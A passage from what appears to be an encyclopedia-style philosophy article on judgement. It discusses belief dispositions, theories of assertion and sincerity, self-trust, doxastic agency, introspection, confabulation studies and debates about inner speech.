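It is harder to say which circumstances count when we ask what a person would have done. Schwitzgebel imagines meeting someone called Jerry at a party and forgetting his name within a minute. As he says "Nice to meet you, Jerry!", he is disposed to give the right name if asked later in the hotel lobby, provided we imagine the name still as prominent in his mind as it is during the introduction, but not if we imagine that his mind has moved on. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a definite fact about whether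 he believes at that moment that the man's name is Jerry. Belief may be indefinite in this way, but it seems quite definite that he takes the man's name to be Jerry as they shake hands. A functionalist about judgement can hold the thinker's immediate state of mind fixed and ask only what the thought would do next if nothing interfered.

We also need to explain why the thought would have those effects. Sealing wax is sticky because it is soft, and we can find out that it is soft without sticking anything to it. Likewise, something about Ana in the second before the crash must explain why she would have turned. Hume would say it was a feeling of conviction, and Price's traditional theorist would say it was her assent. The functionalist can answer that it was the way her thought was connected to the rest of her mind, as with the switch and the lamp. But this answer does not identify the connections,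 which would require a theory of how the mind works, such as one of Carruthers's models.

### Judging one thing and living by another

Schwitzgebel's main example is a philosophy professor called Juliet. She has examined the research on race and intelligence critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term some students look brighter to her than others, and the black students never do. A clever remark surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one. It takes more evidence to convince her that a black job applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

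The lawyer did not count as believing that her client was innocent, because she would not be surprised to learn that he was guilty and did not rely on his innocence outside her work. Juliet's surprise and unguarded conduct also fail to match what she says, so by the same standard she merely accepts that the races are equally intelligent, as a premise for seminars and debates. That result is awkward, because the claim seems unquestionably true to her each time she considers it, and she is not adopting it for some purpose.

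Philosophers have described cases like Juliet's in many different ways. Aaron Zimmerman holds that such a person fully believes in equality, because it would be strange to call her ignorant of it or to offer her more arguments for it. Schwitzgebel points out that two black students she had treated unfairly could properly say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. Tamar Gendler agrees with Zimmerman about the belief, but adds that Juliet has a contrary "alief", a habitual, automatic response. Schwitzgebel replies that habit and reasoning are too entangled to separate this way, since people reason partly out of habit and their automatic reactions often reflect much thought. He makes a similar objection to Frankish's division between conscious beliefs that people can form actively and unconscious ones that they form passively.

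Contrary to Gendler, David Hunter says that Juliet believes the races are unequal, though she wishes she didn't. His view gives no weight to her many egalitarian dispositions. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that people like Juliet switch between the two beliefs, but then it is unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither.

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing. He compares her to his computer, which is mostly stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation, but the most careful answer is to specify when it is likely to crash. He admits that his argument is partly practical. He thinks that if we count Juliet's sincere affirmations as her beliefs, we will too easily assume that our own conduct reflects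 what we profess. A reader who does not share that concern could describe the same facts in Gendler's terms.

Schwitzgebel has no doubt that Juliet judges the races to be intellectually equal, whatever she believes. He does not try to define judging by the dispositions that make up belief. If her belief is an in-between case but her judgement is not, judging cannot simply be having a thought with the full effects of a belief.

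A functionalist could limit the effects of judging to what a person says and how she explicitly reasons. Juliet's thought has these effects, but so does the lawyer's, since she argues in court that her client is innocent and reasons from that claim all day. Juliet would also tell herself in private that the races are equal, while the lawyer would not tell herself that her client is innocent. But people also rehearse and recall sentences in private, so the private statement would have to be sincere, and the difference between sincere and insincere inner speech is part of what the account was meant to explain.

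Alternatively, a functionalist could say that judgements produce the full range of effects unless something interferes. This is plausible for most judgements. When Schwitzgebel hears that John is the new head of his department, he is at once disposed to take his questions to John and to put forms in John's box. It is also plausible in Schwitzgebel's example of Ben, where habit interferes. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and realises that he must take another route, but he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. But Schwitzgebel warns that we could save any generalisation by excusing every exception to it. Juliet's reactions have gone against her judgement for years, and at some point it becomes arbitrary to attribute them to interference.

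Schwitzgebel also says that avowing something is partly a commitment to bring the rest of one's conduct into line with it. Juliet's students can reproach her for not living up to what she says, whereas nobody could reproach a lump of salt for failing to dissolve in water, even though it is disposed to do so.

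## The view that judging is a commitment, like assertion

Some philosophers think that people are answerable for their judgements in much the way that Juliet is answerable to her students for what she tells them. When Ana judges at the junction that the bridge is closed, she takes a position that she might have to defend. She takes no such position while looking at her map. The comparison with speech goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes thinking as a silent conversation in which the soul asks itself questions, answers them, affirms and denies. Michael Dummett said more exactly that judging is to grasping a thought as asserting is to expressing one. How much this explains depends on what asserting is, and philosophers disagree about that too.

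### What asserting is

Suppose three people say "The bridge is closed". An actor says it as a line in a play. A ferry operator who knows that the bridge is open says it to a motorist to sell him a ticket. A woman reads it aloud to her husband from a headline in an old newspaper. Only the ferry operator asserts that the bridge is closed, and he doesn't judge that it is, because he is lying.

The most familiar theory holds that to assert something is to express a belief. Frege called an assertion the outward sign of a judgement, but the ferry operator has no such judgement to express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several revisions to this theory. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish say that expressing a belief means intending the hearer to take the speaker's words as a reason to think the speaker has that belief. The ferry operator intends this, while the actor and the woman with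 the newspaper do not. But a suspect who keeps repeating an alibi with no hope of convincing anyone still asserts it. Max Black and Donald Davidson suggest that a speaker who asserts something represents himself as believing it. This covers the suspect, but an actor playing an honest man also represents himself as believing his lines, at least in one sense, and it is hard to say in what sense he does not.

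Moran (2005) argues in *Problems of Sincerity* that some assertions have nothing to do with showing what one believes. One of his examples is a student who is asked in an exam to explain the causes of the American Civil War and gives the lectures' account, which plays down slavery. The student is unconvinced by this account, but he isn't trying to mislead the teacher, who only wants to know whether he understood the lectures. One could object that he is only reporting what the lecturer said, which would make him more like the woman with the newspaper. Moran's other example, a speaker who leads someone through a proof, is harder to dismiss because the speaker wants the reasons to convince the listener, whatever he himself believes.

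Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Other philosophers prefer a rule requiring truth, justification or belief. The ferry operator counts as asserting that the bridge is closed because the rule applies to him, even though he breaks it. Ana also breaks it, innocently, if she repeats to her brother what she read on a prankster's sign. The actor and the woman with the newspaper break no rule by saying something they don't know. This definition sorts the cases correctly, but it doesn't explain why the rule applies to the ferry operator and not to the actor.

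The commitment view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) calls it, gives a possible answer. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, someone who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged, and entitles others to repeat it and reason from it. If the motorist asks the ferry operator how he knows, the ferry operator owes him an answer, even if he can only give another lie. A spectator who asked the actor the same question would have misunderstood what a play is, and the woman can reply that she was only reading. The theory handles lies easily because people can take on responsibilities they don't intend to meet.

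Robert Stalnaker describes assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, his term for what the speakers in a conversation take for granted. If nobody objects, they can rely on it in what they say next. The ferry operator proposes to add the closure to what he and the motorist take for granted. The actor adds it only to the story, and the woman adds only that a newspaper once said so. But someone who says "Let's suppose the bridge is closed" also adds to the common ground, because it need only contain what people accept for the purposes of the conversation. Stalnaker's model therefore does not distinguish asserting from supposing. Applied to thought, it would not distinguish judging from what the defence lawyer does when she adds her client's innocence to her premises.

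### Lying and sincerity

The ferry operator's lie has the full force of an assertion and lacks only sincerity. Moran distinguishes two senses of "express" to explain how the operator can express a belief he doesn't have. If we say that a woman's manner expresses her confidence, and then learn that she was terrified, we withdraw the remark. If she had announced that she was confident, she would have expressed confidence whatever she felt. The ferry operator expresses the belief that the bridge is closed in this second sense, though his lie may also express contempt for the motorist in the first.

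On the standard account of sincerity, which philosophers often trace to John Searle, a person asserts something insincerely if and only if she does not believe it. Moran thinks sincerity depends instead on what the speaker takes herself to believe. For example, a man who has repressed his belief that he is a coward might, for his own reasons, tell someone that he is one. He says what he believes, but he is insincere because he does not take himself to believe it. Moran's account suits Juliet better than the standard one. She takes herself to believe that the races are equally intelligent, so she is sincere in saying so, even if it is unclear whether she believes it.

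Unnsteinsson (2023), in *Authentic Speech and Insincerity*, distinguishes sincerity from genuineness, which requires the speaker to want the hearer to believe what she says. The ferry operator is genuine but insincere. A man who tells the truth to mislead someone he expects to disbelieve him is sincere but not genuine.

Unnsteinsson also argues that people can be insincere to themselves. This is a problem for the view that judging is simply asserting inwardly. If Ana tells herself "I'm not tired" on a long drive, knowing that she is, she may have made an inner assertion, but she has not judged that she isn't tired. Requiring the inner assertion to be sincere would exclude this case. But sincerity depends on what one believes, or takes oneself to believe, so judging would then depend on belief instead of on anything special to assertion.

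### Hinchman on inviting one's own trust

Hinchman (2007), in *Judging as Inviting Self-Trust*, compares judging to telling someone something. If Ana tells her brother that the bridge is closed, she invites him to trust her, and he can take her word for it without examining her evidence. On Hinchman's view, when Ana judges that the bridge is closed, she similarly invites her own trust, and in believing it she accepts the invitation. Half an hour later, she doesn't go back over her evidence, because she trusts her earlier judgement. Hinchman points out that people say "I don't trust my own judgement" but not "I don't trust my own belief". On his account, this is because a person who believes something has already trusted her judgement.

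Ana presents herself to herself as having what he calls conclusive warrant, which is support good enough for knowledge if the proposition is true. A judgement based on the prankster's sign can therefore be false without being careless. More precisely, Ana judges that the bridge is closed if and only if she is disposed to act, in thought or in deed, as if:

- she has conclusive warrant for thinking that it is closed;
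- she is disposed to act as if she has this warrant; and
- she has the warrant because she is disposed in this way.

The third condition sounds absurd, since nothing about Ana's dispositions could show that a bridge is closed. Hinchman answers that her evidence is still the sign that the bridge is closed. She relies on herself only to know when she has enough evidence to stop inquiring. A cook similarly relies on her own eye to tell when bread is done, although the heat bakes it.

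This reliance on herself is what judging adds to silently saying "The bridge is closed". When Ana recalls the line from the radio, she may not treat any question about the bridge as settled. When she supposes that the bridge is closed, she may reason as if she had good grounds for it, but she does not take her readiness to do so as a sign that she has them. The lawyer, likewise, does not take her willingness to argue from her client's innocence as a sign that she has established it.

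Hinchman thinks that how much evidence is enough depends partly on practical matters. People often stop deliberating because they have run out of time, which is not evidence for either answer. He explains this by saying that the stakes determine how strong the evidence has to be. To judge, Ana has to gauge what someone in circumstances like hers would need to rely on her word. A road sign is enough for a dinner guest, but an ambulance driver might need to radio ahead. Hinchman says that if Ana could not give her word to any possible listener, she has not made a judgement.

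This seems too demanding, because people often say they believe things they don't claim to know. Richard Armitage, a former US deputy secretary of state, told the journalist Seymour Hersh that he believed Iran had a secret nuclear weapons programme but did not know it. Hinchman replies that Armitage was acknowledging how high the standard is for such a claim from an official like him. It would have been bizarre for him to say the same about rain he could see through his office window. But on this reading Armitage's "I believe it" expresses little more than a hypothesis, and he may well have meant more.

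The account also allows for judging without believing. A hiker who is giddy with good news loses the trail, looks around briefly and concludes that it is "over there". Then she worries that her mood has made her too easily satisfied. Her worry is about how much evidence she should have required, and Hinchman argues that she can think about this without reconsidering where the trail is, whereas she would have to reconsider that if she thought she had misread the evidence. So she has judged where the trail is, but does not yet trust her judgement enough to believe it. He suggests that someone in her position might say "I'd have to say" that the trail is over there. That sounds more like a best guess, though, and if it is one, she hasn't judged.

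### Shah and Velleman on aiming at the truth

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, use "affirming" for any way of presenting something to oneself as true, including judging, telling oneself a story and adopting a hypothesis. Judging differs from the others, they argue, because the person aims to affirm the proposition only if it is true. This explains why people cannot judge arbitrarily. Ana can affirm on a whim that the bridge is open, but she would be daydreaming, not judging, because she would not be trying to get it right.

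Aiming at the truth is not enough for judging, however, since the quiz contestant who guesses at random does that too. On Hinchman's account, her guess is not a judgment, because she doesn't treat herself as having conclusive warrant. His account is compatible with the view that judging aims at the truth, since he grants that judging is subject to a standard of truth and adds a requirement about how much support the judge takes herself to have.

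Shah and Velleman argue that the same standard of truth is part of the concept of belief. They imagine someone who hears the president claim that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction and naturally asks, "Should I believe that?" This question immediately gives way to the question of whether Iraq has the weapons, a feature they call transparency. The question of whether to suppose something for the sake of argument is not transparent in this way, because it may be useful to suppose something false.

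Their explanation is that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and that anyone who asks whether to believe something already applies this standard. They do not think the tendency of beliefs to respond to evidence is enough of an explanation. Wishful thinking sometimes influences beliefs too, but people deliberating about whether to believe something cannot settle the question by considering what it would be nice to believe. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, deny that a norm explains this. The norm does leave something unexplained, because people can usually recognise a norm and still decide to break it, as speeding drivers do.

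Someone who asks "Do I believe that the bridge is closed?" also tends to end up asking whether it is closed, but less reliably. If Ana wants to know what she already believed, she should ask herself whether the bridge is closed and note her first response without reasoning, since reasoning might change her mind. If she wants to know what she believes now, she can usually find out by considering the evidence and reaching a judgement.

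Judging that something is true does not always lead a person to believe it. Shah and Velleman describe a passenger who concludes that her plane won't crash but, because of a phobia, still believes that it will. Hinchman objects that, by their own standards, her fear is too unresponsive to the truth to count as a belief. He thinks she merely fails to believe what she has judged, because the fear may prevent her from trusting her judgement. Shah and Velleman could reply that they require beliefs to be responsive to evidence only to some extent, but they would still need to show that her fear is responsive enough.

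### Commitments that nobody else can enforce

If Ana promises to phone her brother, he can release her from the promise. If she makes a commitment to herself, she is the one who can release herself, so she can apparently do so whenever she likes. She can drop a resolution to learn Portuguese this way, but she can't just decide to stop judging that the bridge is closed.

One reply is that judging creates no obligation to oneself. If a judgement is correct only when it is true, as Shah and Velleman hold, nobody can waive that standard. They do allow some freedom to withdraw a judgement or to hold back from believing. Someone who adds up a long column of figures may decide not to believe the total until she has checked it. She then treats it as a hypothesis, which she may do even though it might be false, provided she is prepared to keep testing it. Ana can likewise withdraw her judgement about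 the bridge and treat the closure as something to check, but she has no right to call it a hypothesis if she has no interest in checking.

Hinchman can reply that the standard for Ana's judgement depends on what other people would need if they relied on her, so she cannot relax it to suit herself, even for thoughts she will never share.

Both replies explain why Ana can't release herself at will, but they make judging less like asserting as Brandom describes it. The ferry operator owes the motorist an answer because he has invited that motorist to rely on him. At the junction, Ana hasn't invited anyone else to rely on her. If her judgement is false, it is mistaken whether or not anyone uses it, just as a wrong sum is.

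Infants and animals are another difficulty. A dog hears a car, pricks up its ears, recognises the engine and runs to the door. It seems to have gone from being unsure to taking its owner to be home, but it cannot give anyone its word or defend a claim. Hinchman requires only a minimal kind of self-consciousness, and says that people can meet his conditions without thinking about themselves. But on his account, judging also involves a sense of what possible listeners would need, which a dog presumably lacks and a young baby has not yet developed.

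Shah and Velleman can describe the dog more easily, because they say that many beliefs come from perception without the believer aiming at anything. The dog could therefore believe that its owner is home without having judged it. A defender of the commitment view could accept this and reserve the word "judge" for creatures who can answer for what they think. But the change in the dog resembles the change in Ana when she reads the sign, so if the dog can stop being unsure without making a commitment, perhaps Ana can too.

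### Whether the explanation is circular

If asserting is expressing a belief and judging is asserting inwardly, then judging is expressing a belief to oneself. This explains judging in terms of the belief it often produces. To avoid this, we need a theory of assertion that doesn't rely on belief. Williamson's rule relies on knowledge, so it also relies on belief if knowledge requires belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports that some philosophers also propose knowledge as the norm of belief itself. If they are right, asserting and believing have the same norm, but this doesn't explain either in terms of the other.

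Brandom has a better chance of avoiding the circle, because he describes assertion in terms of the commitments and entitlements people attribute to one another. A critic can object that attributing a commitment to someone is already judging that she has it. Brandom answers that people first attribute commitments in practice, by challenging each other and relying on each other's claims, and only later think about commitments as such. But the motorist challenges the ferry operator because he takes the operator to have said that the bridge is closed, and this seems to be a judgement about what the operator said.

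Hinchman accepts that his own account is only "quasi-reductive". He explains the act of judging in terms of dispositions, but describes those dispositions in terms of warrant. He thinks we can't explain warrant without appealing to knowledge, or knowledge without appealing to judging. The account can still be informative, because we can learn from it how judging differs from supposing and imagining. But someone who wanted to learn what it is to take anything to be true would already need to understand that to follow the account.

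### How judging is related to the belief it produces

Shah and Velleman call the transition from judging to lasting belief familiar, but say that exactly how people accomplish it is "ineffable". Many philosophers seem to assume that the transition is causal, so that Ana's judgement at the junction causes a separate event, her coming to believe that the bridge is closed.

Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, finds the view that a judgement only causes a belief hard to reconcile with how people think of making up their minds. A person who deliberates about whether the bridge is closed wants to find out, and when she reaches a judgement, she takes herself to have found out. If the judgement only causes the belief, she has not yet reached her goal when she judges, but has only done something that will get her there if all goes well. Matthew Boyle makes the same point,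 saying that judging completes the project and is not a step towards completing it. Jenkins thinks this is a good reason to look for an alternative, though not a decisive one.

Jenkins holds that when someone comes to believe something by judging it, the judging and the coming to believe are the same event. He takes the idea from Ryle's example of a man who contracts his eyelid, thereby winks, and thereby signals to an accomplice. These are three descriptions of one event, not three acts in a row. Similarly, a couple's getting married does not cause them to become married. Jenkins does not claim that every judgement is a coming to believe, since someone who judges what she already believes does not acquire the belief again. He can allow this because he identifies particular events with each other, not the two kinds of event.

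Boyle argues against any such view. Suppose Ana judges that the bridge is closed. If she believes this when she judges it, the belief already exists, so her judging can't be the act of forming it. If she doesn't, her judging can at best cause a later belief.

Jenkins replies with the example of an employer who has the authority to dismiss people by saying "You're fired". We could ask in the same way whether the employee is jobless when he says this. If she is, it seems that she was already jobless and he hasn't really fired her. If she isn't, it seems that he hasn't fired her either. But employers do fire people, so the argument must be mistaken. The mistake is to infer that she was jobless before he spoke from the fact that she is jobless when he speaks. Similarly, Ana believes that the bridge is closed when she judges that it is, but did not believe it beforehand.

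This is a good reply to the dilemma, but it leaves open what makes a judgement a coming to believe. An employer with the right authority makes someone jobless just by saying the words, but the nervous passenger cannot make herself believe that the plane is safe just by judging that it is. If believing involves a wide range of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel holds, whether her judgement is also a coming to believe depends on the rest of her mind. Jenkins can accept this, because in one of his own examples, parking on double yellow lines can be the same event as becoming a lawbreaker only where there is a law against it.

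The dispute bears on whether people are active in forming beliefs. Boyle challenges anyone who says people are active to explain what kind of control they have over their beliefs, given that they cannot believe at will. His own answer relies on his claim that belief is itself an act.

Jenkins thinks ordinary action is enough. People can decide to reason about a question, and their reasoning may include judgements in which they come to believe something, even if those judgements are not themselves actions. He compares this to a pianist who plays a fast phrase on purpose, although she may not decide to play each note. His account fits Ana at her map well, if she sets out to settle whether the bridge is closed and succeeds. It is less helpful at the junction, where there may be no reasoning for her to control, although her brother can still ask her how she knows.

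## Can you tell from experience whether you are judging?

Suppose Ana's brother asks her that evening whether she had concluded that the bridge was closed when "The bridge is closed" went through her head, or was only working out what to tell him. She would probably answer without hesitation. There is an argument that she can't know whether she was judging by remembering what the thought was like, although that is the natural explanation of how she knows.

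### The argument in four steps

On another day Ana is at home, inventing an excuse for missing dinner. To make it convincing, she imagines the whole episode, in which she drives to the river, reads a detour sign and concludes that the bridge is closed. The sentence goes through her mind in the same inner voice as at the junction, and with the same air of certainty. The argument then runs as follows:

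1. The words, the inner voice and the sense of confidence that are present when Ana judges that the bridge is closed can also be present when she imagines judging it.
2. Whether she is judging depends on what led to the thought, what it commits her to or what it will do.
3. Her experience at the time contains none of these things.
4. So she cannot settle whether she is judging by inspecting her experience.

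Someone who thinks that judging depends on a thought's later role can accept all three premises, because the thought's effects have not happened yet and Ana does not experience the connections in her mind that will produce them. The commitment view can accept them too. Committing oneself may feel no different from merely entertaining a thought, just as a signature practised on scrap paper may look exactly like the one on a mortgage. But a defender of this view may not care much about the conclusion, since people don't usually find out what they have committed themselves to by examining how it felt.

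Hume would reject the first premise, because on his theory an imagined thought that really had the feeling of belief would be a belief. Kriegel can accept it, since he separates confidence from judging. But he rejects the second premise, because he thinks that how a thought presents its content at the time makes it a judgement. The second premise is also false on the assent view, since assent is an act that occurs at that moment, not a cause or effect of the thought. Whether Ana could detect assent by inspection depends on whether people feel themselves assenting. Price might add that during the rehearsal she only imagines being confident.

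Those who think that predicating is already judging disagree with one another here. Hanks can say that the imagined scene cancels Ana's predication. This is close to the second premise because it makes her act depend on its surroundings. Rödl rejects the third premise because he thinks that judging includes an awareness of judging.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that Ana's experience can't guarantee that she is judging. A sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, and a burn from a lamp could look the same, so nobody can settle whether a burn is a sunburn by examining the skin. But a doctor who examines the skin will usually be right. Ana's experience could likewise be good evidence that she is judging, if thoughts that sound and feel a certain way are usually judgements.

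The third premise also covers only the thought itself. At the junction Ana remembers seeing the sign a moment earlier, and at home she remembers deciding to invent an excuse, so she can tell the two thoughts apart by what came before them. But then she is using her circumstances to work out what she is doing, much as her brother would. Carruthers thinks people generally have to find out what they are thinking this way.

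### Carruthers on interpreting one's own inner speech

Carruthers asks what happens when the sentence "I just have time to get to the bank" goes through someone's mind. The sentence could be about money or a river. If it only expresses a thought she has already had in some other form, her mind has to work out which thought that was. Carruthers thinks it does so as it would with another person's remark, by drawing on her recent thoughts, her current goals and her knowledge that there is no river nearby. She doesn't notice any of this, and the words seem to arrive with their meaning already attached, as other people's words usually do.

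One objection is that the thinker already knows what she meant. Carruthers replies that this assumes she has direct knowledge of her own intention, which is the kind of knowledge in dispute. Another objection is that the sentence gets its meaning from the thought that caused it. Carruthers agrees, but says this doesn't help whatever part of the mind has to use the sentence. A speaker's remark also gets its meaning from her thought, but the listener still has to interpret it. If the part of the mind that uses the sentence had access to the thought, he argues, it would not need the sentence.

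That last step assumes that the point of inner speech is to give one part of the mind access to what another part is thinking. But inner speech may have other uses. According to *When Inner Speech Misleads* (2018), much of the time it regulates behaviour and focuses attention. Ana might repeat "The bridge is closed" to stop herself from driving to the river out of habit, which would be useful even if she already knew what she thought.

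The bank example is also about what a sentence means, whereas Ana's brother wants to know whether she was judging it true. But as Wilkinson (2020) points out in *The Agentive Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, the argument implies that people must also interpret their own utterances to find out whether they are asserting something, asking a question or giving an order. Ana would have to work out in the same way whether she was judging or rehearsing.

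Carruthers originally used the argument to defend the idea that some inner sentences are thoughts. He held that a thought is conscious only if the thinker knows about it without interpretation. If inner sentences merely express thoughts, people know those thoughts only by interpreting the sentences, and he argued that they know their wordless thoughts by interpretation too. So either some inner sentences are thoughts or nobody has conscious thoughts of the kind that can be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that thoughts are always unconscious, and that only sensory states, such as visual images and inner speech, are available to the mechanism people use to work out what someone is thinking.

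On this later view there are no conscious judgements. Ana judges unconsciously that the bridge is closed, the sentence runs through her head, and she infers from the sentence and the situation what she has judged. She still makes judgements, and she is usually right about what they are. The claim that they are unconscious depends on the requirement that people know their conscious thoughts without interpretation. Carruthers takes this to be part of the ordinary idea of consciousness, and tells readers who disagree that they can stop reading. A reader who disagrees could accept everything he says about the bank and conclude only that people know their conscious judgements by interpreting themselves.

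### What the confabulation studies show

Carruthers also relies on studies of confabulation, in which people sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson are most associated with this research. In the best-known experiment, people choose from a row of identical garments. They strongly favour those on the right, but when asked why, they mention the garment's quality, appearance or colour and never its position. These explanations must be false, because the garments do not differ. People can give them within seconds of choosing, so they have probably not just forgotten the real reason.

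In another study, people who were paid to play with a puzzle said they found it less interesting than unpaid players did, but their reports did not match how much they played with it in their free time. They seem to have assumed they were playing for the money. People are also poor at saying which parts of a job application made them want to interview the candidate. Outsiders who have only heard a description of the study make the same mistakes, which suggests that participants rely on the same general ideas about what influences people.

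Carruthers's most striking cases involve patients whose surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter flashes the instruction "Walk!" so that only the right half receives it. The right half can understand the word but cannot produce speech. The patient gets up, and when someone asks what he is doing, the left half, which did not receive the instruction, may answer that he is going to get a Coke. This explanation seems as obvious to him as a true one would.

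Most of these mistakes are about why people do things. A shopper who says she chose the right-hand shirt because it was better made is wrong about why she chose it, but she may still be right that she judges it to be better made. The experiment gives no reason to think she is only imagining this judgement. Similarly, Ana might think the sign convinced her when in fact the sight of other cars turning back did. She would still be right that she was convinced.

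The puzzle study is more relevant to the question, because the players misdescribe an attitude as well as its cause. But their interest in the puzzle is a lasting attitude, not a momentary judgement. The patient who gets up is wrong about what he is doing at that moment, but the half of his brain that produces his answer did not start the action.

Carruthers accepts that people who sometimes interpret themselves need not always do so. But he argues that it is simpler to suppose that they always do, since nobody has explained what would distinguish the cases in which they don't. Yet he observes that when ordinary people confabulate, the true cause of what they thought or did is not part of common-sense psychology. For example, few shoppers would expect a shirt's position to affect how well made it seemed. This suggests an answer to his challenge. People may have to interpret themselves to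 know what caused their thoughts, but not to know what they are thinking.

If people know their own minds only by interpretation, those who struggle to work out what others think should also struggle to know their own thoughts. Wilkinson, who rejects this theory, grants that research on autism seems to confirm the prediction. But he replies that the experiments on autism and confabulation create unusual situations in which people have to step back and interpret themselves.

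### Catching thoughts with a beeper

The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt asks people to describe their experience without explaining it. His subjects wear a pager that beeps at irregular intervals during the day. At each beep they try to freeze whatever is in their minds and immediately take notes, which they later expand on in interviews. Carruthers reports that every subject in Hurlburt's early studies described some inner speech, though the proportion varied from person to person. Subjects also described visual images, feelings and wordless thoughts.

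Hurlburt calls a thought without words or images "unsymbolized thinking". If a beep had caught Ana at the junction, she might have reported thinking that the bridge was closed, although she had no sentence or picture in mind. Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, considers such thoughts a serious problem for the view that people find out what they think by interpreting their inner speech. She adds that some people report little or no inner speech, and it is hard to believe that they don't know what they are thinking.

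Carruthers thinks that reports of wordless thoughts result from interpretation. On his view, when the beep sounds, Ana notices that she is turning the wheel away from the river and infers what she must have been thinking. She does this so quickly that it seems to her like direct knowledge. The beeper cannot show whether he is right, because Ana would give the same report if she did know her thought directly.

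Researchers can check some reports of inner experience against other evidence. Gauker (2026), in *Symposium on Inner Speech*, introduces two studies that do this. Olga Kepinska, Jutta Mueller and colleagues scanned people's brains at rest and compared the scans with questionnaire answers. People who reported more inner speech had more cross-talk between the brain's language network and regions involved in, for example, abstract reasoning. Bo Yao showed people blurred videos of everyday objects that sharpened over ten seconds, and asked them to press a key when they recognised each object. They did this while either repeating "aluminium", to block their inner speech, or tapping a foot. In a pilot with 24 people, blocking inner speech seemed to change when they decided, and the effect depended on how verbal they said their thinking was.

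These findings suggest that people are not just guessing when they report how much they talk to themselves, although Yao's results are preliminary. Together, the findings are weaker evidence that reports of particular moments are accurate, because someone may know that she talks to herself a lot and still be wrong about what was in her mind when the beeper went off.

An accurate report might not answer the brother's question either. "Inner speech" describes the form of a thought, and Ana's sentence has that form both when she judges and when she rehearses. Hurlburt and colleagues later distinguished inner speaking, in which people seem to be producing the words, from inner hearing, in which they seem to be listening to them. This distinction might help separate Ana's judgement from the radio line, if she hears the line in the newsreader's voice. But *When Inner Speech Misleads* points out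 that someone who imagines walking up to another person and talking to them may also experience inner speaking. Ana's rehearsal may therefore involve inner speaking just as her judgement does, as the first premise of the argument requires.

### Gregory on the feeling of sincerity

Perhaps people can feel a difference that Hurlburt's categories miss. Gregory, in *Speaking Sense*, holds that a sincere assertion feels different from an insincere one, whether the speaker makes it aloud or silently. He imagines a meteorologist explaining a weather system to her friend Cameron, who says "This is interesting." In one version Cameron is enjoying the lesson and means what he says, and in the other neither is true. Gregory thinks Cameron's experience clearly differs between the two versions, even though his words are the same.

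Gregory also thinks that sincere assertions share a feeling, whatever their content. He thinks someone who sincerely asserts that snow is white and then that grass is green will notice the same feeling both times. He admits that his only evidence is introspection, and that readers who do not find the difference in their own experience will not be convinced.

On his view, asserting something with this feeling justifies a person in thinking that she believes it. The view combines direct awareness with interpretation. Ana may have to interpret "I just have time to get to the bank" to know that it is about money, but she can feel that she means it. This would explain why she knows her own mind in a different way from her brother's, since she never feels his sincerity.

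Gregory supports the view by applying it to a puzzle from G. E. Moore, who observed that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", although both halves could be true. On Gregory's account, a person who sincerely asserts the first half has a reason to think that she believes it, and then denies that she does. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't favour the feeling of sincerity over other sources of self-knowledge. If she knew in some other way that she believed she had been to the pictures, it would be just as absurd for her to deny believing it.

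The feeling can mislead. Someone who has been looking at photographs of the Sydney Opera House might say in a quiz that Sydney is the capital of Australia, feel sincere, and then realise that she has believed all along that it is Canberra. So Gregory claims only that the feeling provides fallible justification. But she plausibly did judge for a moment that the capital was Sydney, so the feeling may be a better guide to judgements than to beliefs.

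However, Cameron is enjoying himself in only one version of the example, so his experience would differ between the two whatever he said. The example also contrasts sincerity with insincerity, whereas Ana needs to distinguish judging from imagining that she judges. When she imagines reading the sign and reaching her conclusion, she may also imagine feeling sincere. Gregory could reply that an imagined feeling is no more a feeling than an imagined toothache is a toothache. Even if so, Ana would have to tell whether she felt sincere or only imagined it, which is much like her original question.

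### The 2026 debate about real and imagined speech

Gregory writes about assertions in inner speech, but he has come to doubt that people really make any. He introduced a 2026 online symposium on inner speech, where this was one of the main questions. If inner speech is only imagined sound, as Gregory suggests it might be, a student who silently says "I think, therefore I am" has not said anything true.

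Langland-Hassan, in *Are there Words in My Head?*, points out that people can use inner speech to check that "lie" rhymes with "fly", so it must make them aware of how the words sound. But when someone imagines a car horn, there is no horn or honking in her head, so imagining the sound of a word may not put a word there either. He considers a suggestion by Gregory and Daniel Stoljar that inner speech could be both an image of words and an instance of them. Similarly, a photograph of the Hollywood sign represents the word "Hollywood", and a person can also read the word on it.

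Langland-Hassan replies that this works only because the marks on the photograph have the shapes of the letters. A photograph from directly above the sign would show nine bars, which would represent the word without being an instance of it. For an inner sentence to be an instance of the words it represents, it would presumably need their sounds, but inner speech is silent. He leaves open whether people use inner sentences in a way that makes them words. But he warns that using them similarly to words is not enough, because imagining catching a frisbee can improve a person's catching even though there is no frisbee.

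The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gauker's earlier work among defences of the idea that inner speech is real speech. He now says that inner speech only represents speech that never took place, but he thinks it can still be about the world. A recording of a news bulletin represents both the newsreader's voice and the events she describes. Gauker thinks an inner sentence similarly represents both an utterance and what that utterance would be about.

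Munroe takes the opposite side in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*. He argues that people plan inner and outer speech in much the same way, but suppress the movements of the mouth and throat in inner speech. They also use both for similar purposes, such as encouragement. People tend to tell themselves "You can do it!", as they would tell a friend, and this tends to motivate them more than "I can do it!"

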